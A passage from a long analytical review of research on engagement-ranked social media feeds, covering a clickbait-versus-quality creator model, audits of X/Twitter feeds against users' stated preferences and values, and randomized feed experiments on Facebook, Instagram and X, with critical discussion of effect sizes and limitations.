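This is good evidence for algorithmic learning, though Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out an advertising effect. Some details fit their explanation poorly. Celebrity entertainment came only eighth among the categories that gained share after the campaign, which is odd if the system had discovered a taste for celebrities. Their explanation also predicts the largest changes for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Late nights may also have caused part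 of the change in the feed, because the platform takes the time of day into account when it ranks videos and may show more games to people who are awake at 3 a.m.

Late-night use fell slightly among the users who needed the reminders least, those who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, but this could easily be chance. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or satisfaction, so the other users may have been enjoying better videos, losing sleep they would regret, or both.

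### Creators who choose between quality and clickbait

A recommender can only choose from what people make, and what they make depends partly on what it rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for recommendations. Each creator makes one item and decides how much to spend on quality, which is expensive, and on tricks such as sensational headlines, which are cheap. In their main example,

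engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = quality − tricks/t + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the value of an item made with no effort, and γ (below 1) is the cost of tricks relative to quality. Users refuse any item with negative utility for them. The platform shows each user the highest-ranked item they would accept. A creator earns 1 if every user sees their item, and proportionately less if fewer do.

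Creators choose at the same time and vary their choices at random, because a rival could narrowly beat a predictable creator. At equilibrium, no creator can do better by changing strategy. The table applies the equilibrium formulas to two creators, with free tricks (γ = 0) and α = 1. In the first three rows, all users have a tolerance of 1. In the last three, half the users tolerate almost no tricks and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5.

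| Users | Platform's rule | Average quality consumed | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Rank by engagement | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Alike | Rank by quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Alike | Choose at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | Rank by engagement | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Mixed | Rank by quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Mixed | Choose at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that identical users would be better off with random recommendations than with engagement ranking whenever α, the value of an item with neither quality nor tricks, is positive. Creators have no reason to invest in quality or tricks if recommendations are random. Under engagement ranking they invest in both, adding tricks until the user only just accepts the item, which cancels out the value of the quality.

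When users are alike, ranking for engagement still gets the platform the most engagement. When users differ in how well they tolerate tricks, it gets less than ranking for quality would, 0.41 against 0.67. A creator who uses enough tricks to win the tolerant users loses the others. With a smaller audience to win, neither creator puts more than 0.5 into quality, whereas ranking for quality leads them to put in up to 1. A quarter of the time, both creators pursue the tolerant users, and the other users find nothing they would accept. Ranking for quality removes the reason for tricks, so one good item can win everybody. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking for engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking for quality when users have many different levels of tolerance.

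A company could easily miss this loss. If it randomly assigned some users to each ranking rule, both groups would choose from the same items. For any fixed set of items, engagement ranking produces the most engagement by definition, so the users assigned to it would engage more.

The result for user welfare is less general than the table suggests. Using a utility function from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, Immorlica and colleagues found that with two types of user, engagement ranking does better than random recommendations in some cases and worse in others. Ranking by quality is also an ideal, since platforms cannot observe quality directly. And users in the model know before they consume an item whether it is worth their time, although clickbait works largely because people can't tell. If creators could fool them, engagement ranking would probably look worse.

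Immorlica and colleagues also suggest that platforms should publish their formulas, because creators who can game the system with little effort have more left to put into quality. In the example with identical users, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 reduces average quality from 0.67 to 0.14 but raises the user's utility from 0 to 0.08, since creators use fewer tricks. Publishing the formula might therefore improve quality while leaving users slightly worse off.

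The model predicts that items with more tricks will tend to be of higher quality. Immorlica and colleagues tested this with the Twitter survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected, treating an author's anger as a trick and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier posts tended to have more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality, because anger may attract them directly.

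### Has the supply of misinformation changed?

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, applies similar reasoning to false information. The commentary describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, so that people who post learn what spreads and the information available to everyone gradually changes. If so, experiments that change individual users' feeds could find little effect on beliefs even if ranking did serious harm.

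The political scientist Kevin Munger argued on his blog, *Never Met a Science*, that the feedback creators get from their audiences is by far the largest effect of social media. This feedback doesn't necessarily require a ranking algorithm, since creators can also learn from the likes their posts receive in a chronological feed.

There is good evidence that X's ranking promotes the kinds of post that worry Clementson. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that toxic content was 39.2 per cent more common, and polarising content 32.3 per cent more common, in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites audits in which X amplified low-credibility sources. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of Japanese posts on X, found that ragebait (posts designed to provoke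 anger) tends to spread faster than other posts and draws angrier replies.

These findings about what people see and how they respond give creators a reason to write more such posts, but do not show that creators have done so. The Twitter correlation between anger and likes does not show it either, because it could exist even if angry posts had always been popular.

Audience demand is a rival explanation. Media Bias Detector's *examining media coverage of misinformation* cites research by Hosseinmardi and Watts which found that users' own choices drove the consumption of extreme content more than algorithms did. Producers of such content might therefore find an audience under any ranking rule. Exposure can also be much rarer than headlines suggest. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *what public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*, posts by Russian trolls reached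 as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up only about 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. However, these findings also concern what people consume, not what they write. And if tastes drift towards what a system recommends, past ranking partly shapes demand.

Clementson gives a good reason to look beyond individual beliefs, but this evidence does not establish that the supply of misinformation has changed. A direct test would follow the same accounts before and after a change in ranking and count what they post, not what their readers see. X may have made such a test possible. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a Chinese report based on Engadget's coverage, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the company had changed its algorithm after the study that Petrova describes, cutting recommendations of ragebait by an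 order of magnitude. Accounts that used to post ragebait should now post less of it if ranking shapes supply, but about as much as before if they write mainly for followers who seek them out.

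## Audits that compare a feed with what its users say they value

Users may want the angry posts their feeds show them. To check, researchers can record which posts the algorithm picked for a person and which posts a baseline, such as the chronological feed, would have shown at the same moment, then ask that person to judge both sets. Each user's two feeds are compared only with each other, so differences in age or politics between users cannot explain a difference between the feeds.

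Two audits of Twitter, later X, compared the feed with what its users said they valued. Milli and colleagues asked people about individual posts, while researchers in a 2026 study asked them about their values in general.

### Ten posts from each feed

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied and hid the first ten posts of each person's ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, and left out advertisements. Two or three posts usually appeared in both feeds, so each person rated about 18 different posts, shown in a random order that mixed the two feeds. Many people took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

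Participants rated the emotions each post expressed and those it made them feel. If they considered a post political, they also judged its leaning and whether it was hostile to the side opposite its own, and rated how it made them feel about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

Anger was 0.47 standard deviations (SD) higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Partisanship and hostility to the other side were each 0.24 SD higher. Readers' feelings towards their political opponents were 0.17 SD worse, and their feelings towards their own side were 0.08 SD better.

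At least slight anger appeared in 26 per cent of ranked posts, compared with 18 per cent of chronological ones. Hostile posts made up 11.6 per cent of the ranked feed and 8.5 per cent of the chronological feed. The standard deviations here measure the spread between users' averages, which vary less than single posts do. Measured against the spread between single posts, the hostility effect would be only about 0.11 SD.

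The participants' own politics might have biased their ratings, so Milli and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a language model, the questions about the posts themselves. Its answers gave much the same results.

Readers of the ranked feed felt more of all four emotions in the survey. Anger rose by 0.27 SD, happiness and anxiety by 0.12 SD each, and sadness by 0.09 SD. The researchers had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether a ranking brings users back.

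Participants reported these reactions to single posts straight after reading them. The reactions show that the algorithm selects posts that make people feel worse about their opponents, but the feeling may fade within hours. Participants also had to read every post, whereas on Twitter they could have scrolled past. Detecting a lasting change requires an experiment. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which switching to the ranked feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction.

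### Wanted posts and unwanted politics

Whether people wanted the posts depended on the subject, according to the supplement to the study by Milli and colleagues.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All posts: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All posts: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political posts: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political posts: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Overall, users rated the ranked feed 0.06 SD higher than the chronological feed, a very small advantage, but they rated its political posts 0.18 SD lower. The two feeds contained similar numbers of political posts, so users must have preferred the ranked feed's non-political posts. Someone who uses Twitter for a non-political topic such as basketball was probably slightly better off with the ranked feed.

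Users did not want the ranked political posts more than the chronological ones, which is evidence against the view that the algorithm merely finds the angry posts they would have picked for themselves. But some of their dissatisfaction may have been dislike of the other side rather than of the anger. The ranking doubled the share of right-leaning posts among the political posts shown to left-leaning users, from 8 to 16 per cent, and more than three quarters of the sample leaned left. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning posts was 21 per cent in both feeds.

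The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, so the balance of wanted and unwanted political content could differ in a more representative sample.

### Reuters in one feed, Elon Musk in the other

In this audit, the chronological feed strongly favoured accounts that post all day. The news agency Reuters appeared most often, with 532 posts, against 14 in the ranked feed. A user who follows Reuters and her sister may see ten headlines in the chronological feed and miss her sister's post about having a baby.

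Elon Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feed, about one in twelve of its posts, compared with 151 times in the chronological feed. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. Either way, some of the difference between the two feeds may be specific to Twitter in that month and have little to do with engagement-based ranking.

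Ranking also influences whom people follow and perhaps what creators post, so it affected the chronological feed too. If ranking had already made the posts in that feed angrier, the audit would understate ranking's total effect.

### A feed rebuilt from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. Each post scored 1 if the user wanted posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them. The new feed showed the ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random. A variant subtracted half a point from any post that was hostile to the other side. The table compares the other three feeds with the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

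| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preferences | Stated preferences, hostile posts marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in posts | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship of posts | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Readers' feelings towards opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The stated-preference feed was much calmer than Twitter's and made people happier, but its political posts were also closer to their own views. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the reader's opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side made up 33 per cent of political posts, compared with 34 per cent under Twitter's ranking. The feed did not significantly improve readers' feelings towards their opponents relative to Twitter's ranking.

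So people objected to hostility only when they were its target. This makes stated preferences alone a poor remedy for polarization, even if they are a good guide to what people enjoy.

The variant did better, cutting attacks on the reader's opponents to 17 per cent of political posts. A hostile post that the user wanted still scored 0.5, ahead of any post that left the user indifferent, so the feed satisfied stated preferences just as well. This was possible because many posts tied. The average user wanted about 11 of about 18 posts, more than the feed had room for, so the designer could choose among them on other grounds without overruling the user.

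Both rebuilt feeds are close to a best case because they use each person's actual answer about each post, whereas a company would have to predict most answers from a few surveys. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance. However, about half of the available posts had been picked by Twitter's ranking. A company choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would be glad to read.

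Political loyalty may also be a special case. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Agan and colleagues in which Facebook's engagement-based ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Favouring one's own political side may be more deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect won't remove it.

### Nineteen values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked users about their values instead of about posts. In September and October 2024, shortly before a presidential election, they recruited 715 American X users to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants said how much they cared about 19 basic values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature.

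A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of promotion to the ranked "For You" feed, using only posts from accounts the participants followed. This restriction avoids a weakness of the earlier audit, where the ranked feed also contained more posts by strangers.

The algorithm favoured posts about following rules, keeping society safe and preserving tradition. It held back posts about caring, being dependable, concern for people everywhere and protecting nature.

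To score alignment, Epstein and colleagues compared the order of a person's values with the order in which the algorithm favoured them. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula for 19 values is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (19³ − 19)

The average correlation between users' values and the posts of the accounts they followed was 0.302, so people had mostly chosen accounts that suited them. The correlation with what the algorithm favoured was −0.150. A value's rank on the user's list typically differed from its rank on the other list by about 6.5 places for followed accounts and 8.3 for the algorithm, compared with 7.7 for two unrelated lists. What the algorithm favoured was therefore slightly opposed to users' values, but closer to unrelated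 than to completely opposite.

The results also differed by party.

| Correlation of users' own values with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values they thought it favoured | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
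| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

Members of both parties thought the algorithm suited them better than it did. Both studies found it misaligned for Democrats. For Republicans, one study found it very slightly misaligned and the other very slightly aligned, so it was probably close to neutral.

### Explaining the party difference

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't, and X gave predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of predicted likes. The algorithm may have learned from those replies to show Democrats more posts they would argue with.

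In an article republished by Stuff, members of the team call the weight on replies "the smoking gun". The paper makes a more cautious claim, which fits the evidence better, and leaves the causal test to future work. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies, split between two parties.

The correlations don't fit the explanation very well either. Republicans' likes, reposts and replies all matched their values, but in the first study the algorithm's preferences did not. For Democrats, the algorithm's preferences were further from their values than even their replies were. Rank correlations don't combine in a simple way, so these comparisons can't rule the explanation out, but something besides users' own replies probably influenced the algorithm.

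One possible explanation is what is popular on X generally. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies from all users expressed values closer to those of Republicans. An algorithm that favoured such posts would suit Republicans better even if Democrats never replied to anything. As the paper describes the method, each value also has a single amplification estimate for all users. If so, the scores measure how well the values X amplifies overall match each person's own, and cannot show that a person's replies moved their feed away from their values. Epstein told 404 Media that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that party identities might prompt different reactions, but did not want to speculate further.

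Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the study, also overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures show this only for Democrats' replies. Users were less likely to like or repost such content, and likes and reposts make up nearly all engagement.

The pattern may not be permanent. The earlier *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's ranking gave far-left participants about 22 per cent more exposure to the far-left accounts they followed. That group had only 51 participants, and the true figure could plausibly be from 5 to 43 per cent. The audit also measured who was posting rather than which values the posts expressed. Still, it suggests that the ranking once favoured like-minded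 accounts for some of the users it now seems to suit least. X has also changed how it treats replies since Epstein and colleagues collected their data.

### Letting users set the values

Some of the same researchers have built a tool that re-ranks a feed by values the user selects with sliders. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested it in experiments with 141 and 250 people, described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. The resulting order was almost unrelated to the engagement-based one. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, averaged 0.06, which means that the two rankings put about 53 per cent of pairs of posts in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

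Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want. That is a fair description of the order of posts, but users had some trouble noticing the difference. They recognised the feed ranked by their own settings 72.6 per cent of the time when it used one value and 61.5 per cent when it used several. Switching to such a feed may not improve people's lives much if they often fail to recognise it.

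Epstein acknowledged to 404 Media that a feed ranked by values could also become an echo chamber. He guessed that many people care about seeing diverse views, but said he had no data on this. The users whose feeds Milli and colleagues rebuilt asked for less content from the other side.

### Which feed people say they prefer

In 2026, 46 per cent of Americans said they preferred a chronological feed and 26 per cent an algorithmic one, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But among the heaviest users, 44 per cent preferred an algorithmic feed and 38 per cent a chronological one.

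More of the heaviest users in the poll chose the algorithmic feed than the chronological one, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that they are simply hooked. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, an impulsive user keeps scrolling after he would rather have left, so he should complain about the feed when someone asks him calmly. The algorithm may work better for heavy users, which would explain why they use social media so much, or people may grow fond of whatever they are used to. The poll results are consistent with both explanations. In either case, a company that learns from engagement will get most of its data from heavy users.

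The general public's answer to YouGov is also hard to reconcile with the ratings of individual posts, where Milli and colleagues found a slight preference for the ranked feed. The samples and years differ, and YouGov asked about social media in general. The questions also differ, since someone asked about "algorithms" may think of manipulation and politics, while someone looking at a funny video just wants more like it. Stated preferences depend on what people are asked to judge, so there is no single one to compare with behaviour.

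### Which preference is the better guide

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over survey answers. People lose little by answering inaccurately, they like to make a good impression on researchers, and what they say may not predict what they do. Abstract questions leave more room for idealised answers, so this is a bigger problem for the 19 values than for the ratings of posts. A woman who ranks caring for others highest may use X to follow football transfers, and in that case it is not a failure if her feed contains little about caring.

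Defenders of stated preferences reply that behaviour is ambiguous too. If the same woman answers a cruel post about refugees, the system records a success. She may have replied because she cares about refugees, and may even think the argument was worth having, but she has not asked for more posts like it. The system cannot tell from her reply why she wrote it or whether she wants more, so in this case asking her is better than guessing.

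The evidence does not consistently favour either stated preferences or those inferred from behaviour. Likes and reposts are behaviour, and they agreed with people's stated values in both parties. The assumption that every action means the same thing seems unreliable. Reposts agreed best, but they appear to followers under the user's own name, so people may choose them with the same care for appearances that distorts surveys.

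Platforms can use both engagement and survey answers to rank a feed. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that ranking partly by survey answers can bring users back more often. Platforms still rely mostly on engagement because survey answers are scarce.

A more convincing test of what people want would let them use each feed for several weeks before choosing. They could then base their choice on their experience of both feeds, including any time they felt they had wasted, rather than on ten posts or the word "algorithm".

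## Experiments that switch personalised ranking on or off

Experiments that assign feeds at random and survey people weeks later can show whether a ranked feed changes people's opinions, which ratings of single posts cannot. The largest experiments of this kind, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, found no effect on political attitudes. A later experiment on X found an effect, but only among people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one.

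### Three changes to Facebook in 2020

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part in research. Meta's researchers worked with outside academics, who had the final say on the analysis, and the company could not block publication of the results.

One experiment gave people on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed. Another, with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed posts that other people had reshared. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a third experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of posts from "like-minded" sources, meaning friends, pages and groups that probably shared the user's politics.

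The chronological feed had mixed effects on what people saw, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). On Facebook, political content rose by 15 per cent, and content from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6 per cent of the feed, rose by 69 per cent. Uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent. Facebook's ranking had apparently been limiting content from untrustworthy sources while promoting uncivil posts. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose by 22 per cent and uncivil posts did not fall.

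The chronological feed also reduced the time people spent on the platforms. Participants with the usual ranking spent on average 73 per cent more time a day than American monthly users in general, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, a fall of about a fifth. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* gives the fall as 73 per cent, apparently by misreading the first figure. The Primer also reports that participants spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube, so some replaced one ranked feed with another.

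Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative, partly because people liked its content less and used the platform less. The fall in use is weak evidence for that claim, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model people also leave sooner, and are better off, when a feed becomes less moreish.

Removing reshares cut political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by 31 per cent. It also left people knowing less about the news. Andrew Guess, who co-led the experiment, told Princeton SPIA (2023), his university's school of public affairs, that reshares evidently "make people more knowledgeable". Reshared posts include some unreliable material, but even more from trustworthy sources.

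Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources from 54 to 36 per cent of what participants saw on Facebook. Content from sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, and posts from the other side rose only from 21 to 28 per cent. Time on Facebook did not change significantly. When participants saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than the control group to comment on it or share it, which partly offset the reduction.

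None of the three experiments detectably changed affective polarization. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political attitudes, and seven of the estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 SD. The eighth, 0.056 SD, suggested that people's votes and views of candidates had become slightly more consistent with their ideology, but it was not statistically significant. None of the 272 estimates for subgroups, such as strong conservatives or people with little digital experience, was significant either. In another part of the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removing political advertisements also had no detectable effect on attitudes, knowledge or turnout.

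### How much the null results rule out

Tom Cunningham (2023) complained on his blog that almost everyone discussed whether the experiments had "an effect" and almost nobody discussed its size. All three experiments could rule out effects on affective polarization larger than roughly 0.03 SD. Between 1978 and 2020, the average gap between Americans' warmth toward their own party and toward the other one grew from about 25 to 50 points, or 1.1 SD, so one SD is about 23 points and 0.03 SD is about 0.7 of a point.

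An effect of 0.03 SD is tiny for a single person, but participants answered the survey after an average of about six weeks, and their friends and families kept their usual feeds. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media, over many years and on everybody at once, could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures. That would be 0.3 to 0.6 SD, roughly a quarter to a half of the whole rise since 1978. Since much of that rise came before social media existed, he concludes that the experiments do not rule out that social media caused all of the later growth.

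He doubts that it did, for reasons that do not come from the experiments. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also carry a lot of partisan material, and many other countries with social media show no comparable rise in polarization. His multiplier is a rough guess. If it were 2, the experiments would be much stronger evidence against a large effect.

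Nyhan and colleagues suggest that the null results may reflect how little politics people see. For the median user, political posts and news each made up about 7 per cent of the feed. They also warn that increasing like-minded content might raise polarization more than reducing it would lower polarization. They chose to reduce it rather than increase it for ethical reasons.

### Emergency changes during the experiment

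That autumn, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes designed to limit the spread of false claims about the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess's team had not reported these changes, even though they altered the ranked Facebook feed that the team compared with the chronological one. Bagchi's team used separate data from Meta to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after election day.

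A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes account for a good part, but not all, of the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds. The chronological feed contained 69 per cent more of it than the ranked feed. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, then without them the chronological feed would still have had about 28 per cent more. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues think a surge of election rumours may have hidden a fall of more than 24 per cent.

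Some of the changes ended before the experiment did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the changes, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Facebook stopped demoting posts that matched keywords for voter fraud on 30 November. In early December it stopped demoting posts that its systems classified, with low confidence, as hate speech or incitement. The comparison group's ranking therefore changed during the three months.

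According to Jackson, the original research team stands by its process and results, and points out that it had warned against simple readings of them. The team's paper did acknowledge that a different ranking system might have given different results.

The objection barely affects the finding that people saw quite different feeds and did not change their attitudes, but it weakens the inference that Facebook's ordinary ranking is politically harmless. If Meta had temporarily removed much of the most inflammatory material, the experiment could not measure the effects of that material.

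Nobody can now repeat the experiment on the same feed, because Facebook reduced the visibility of political and civic news in 2021. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that Facebook's ranking updates had an immediate, very large and lasting effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds.

### Turning X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment independently of X, so they did not need the company's permission or data. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them a few dollars to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed, the default, before the experiment, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the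 effects of switching the algorithm both on and off. About 85 per cent of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

The table compares people who switched feeds with people who began on the same feed and stayed there. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
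| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes together | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The only statistically significant results in the table are the first five effects of switching the algorithm on. The effect on the combined index of attitudes plausibly lies between 0.04 and 0.21 SD. An effect of 0.12 SD moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The share of people who called the Trump investigations unacceptable rose from 20 to 25 per cent, and the share with an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33 to 41 per cent. People did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans,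 and they did not dislike the other party more, although researchers have shifted affective polarization by changing the ranking rule itself.

The significant and insignificant effects on the combined index do differ, though the difference in significance alone would not show this. If switching the algorithm off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12 SD, but the published figures imply a plausible range of about −0.03 to +0.06 SD. For engagement, the two effects could well be equal and opposite.

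### New accounts that stay in the feed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to what people do while the algorithm is on. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. News organisations' posts made up 27 per cent of the chronological feed but only 11 per cent of the ranked one. Ranking increased the share of posts from political activists from 22 to 27 per cent, and the share of entertainment posts from 42 to 52 per cent. It also increased the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal ones.

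People who had switched to this feed were more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so a user who later turned the algorithm off would keep seeing them. This could explain why the experiments on X and Facebook had different results. Facebook's users had used a ranked feed for years, and the accounts they had followed in that time would have stayed in their feeds after the ranking stopped.

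Some of the evidence supports this. After the seven weeks, the researchers looked at what a chronological feed would have shown people who had switched to the ranked one. It would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had kept the chronological feed throughout. The increase must come mainly from the accounts they followed, since the algorithm plays no part in a chronological feed. The estimated increase is 9 percentage points, but the plausible range is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5, because few people ran the extension.

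But few people started following conservative accounts. Among the 556 people who had started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account with the algorithm on and 8 per cent did without it, a difference of about ten people. Even if all of them had turned against Zelensky, they could not explain a change of more than 7 points. Existing followers may have added more such accounts, but much of the change in opinion probably came directly from posts that the algorithm showed people. New follows might still explain why an effect lasts, but the researchers only inferred that it would last, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again.

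The two switches also changed the feeds in different ways. Turning the algorithm on brought in more conservative activists and removed liberal news outlets. Turning it off restored news outlets of both leanings and reduced posts by liberal activists, but did not significantly change the share of conservative content, so users had little reason to become less conservative. Accounts they had followed earlier may explain why that share did not change significantly, but the experiment cannot separate this from other differences between the two groups of users.

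Gauthier and colleagues also note that their mechanism fits a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook for a month became less polarized. Cunningham's reading of the experiment weakens this support. The polarization measure combined seven items, and the largest effect was on how often people recalled seeing news that helped them understand each party. Without that item, the overall effect halves and is no longer significant. Neither measure of affective polarization changed significantly.

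### Twelve hundred people in one summer

The positive result comes from the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed by choice, about half of whom switched. This group was slightly older than the other participants, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other on such traits, and the results held. Reweighting can't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control, and people who avoid an algorithm may react to it differently from people who are happy with it.

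Since the ranked feed was the default, many of these users had probably tried it before they turned it off. If first exposure has lasting political effects, these users should already have experienced some of them. The experiment may therefore have measured the effects of returning to ranking, or of being introduced to the version that X ran after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Either experience would differ somewhat from a new user's first weeks on the platform.

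The sample was too small to test subgroups reliably, but the change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. The evidence for it therefore comes from perhaps 650 people. This pattern also makes it less likely that the feed can persuade users in general, because the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds rose too, from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent.

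The finding is unlikely to be a fluke. Gauthier and colleagues registered the experiment in advance, about equal shares of each group dropped out, and the combined index would show an effect this large by chance only about four times in a thousand. For the reasons above, though, a repeat on another platform, or on X in another year, could easily come out differently.

The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks it was a by-product of ranking by engagement. The most engaging political posts happened to be conservative, and they might not be elsewhere.

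Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, found some support for this when they reanalysed the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. In a balanced sample of left- and right-leaning participants, several right-wing commentators were among the ten accounts that reached the most people in the ranked feed. Right-leaning accounts in general gained more from ranking, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether the account was verified and whether Musk had replied to or reposted it.

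Agitating posts would be a by-product of engagement, but Musk's attention may have helped accounts either through ordinary engagement, since he had an enormous following, or through code that favoured him. The analysis is also correlational, so it cannot show that a left-wing account would have done as well by behaving the same way.

The pattern may have changed by the 2024 election. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found that the algorithm amplified left-leaning users and reduced exposure to right-leaning ones for test accounts that followed the left, and did the reverse for accounts that followed the right. Such an algorithm might push the two sides apart, which the 2023 experiment could not have tested.

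### Twitter's own control group

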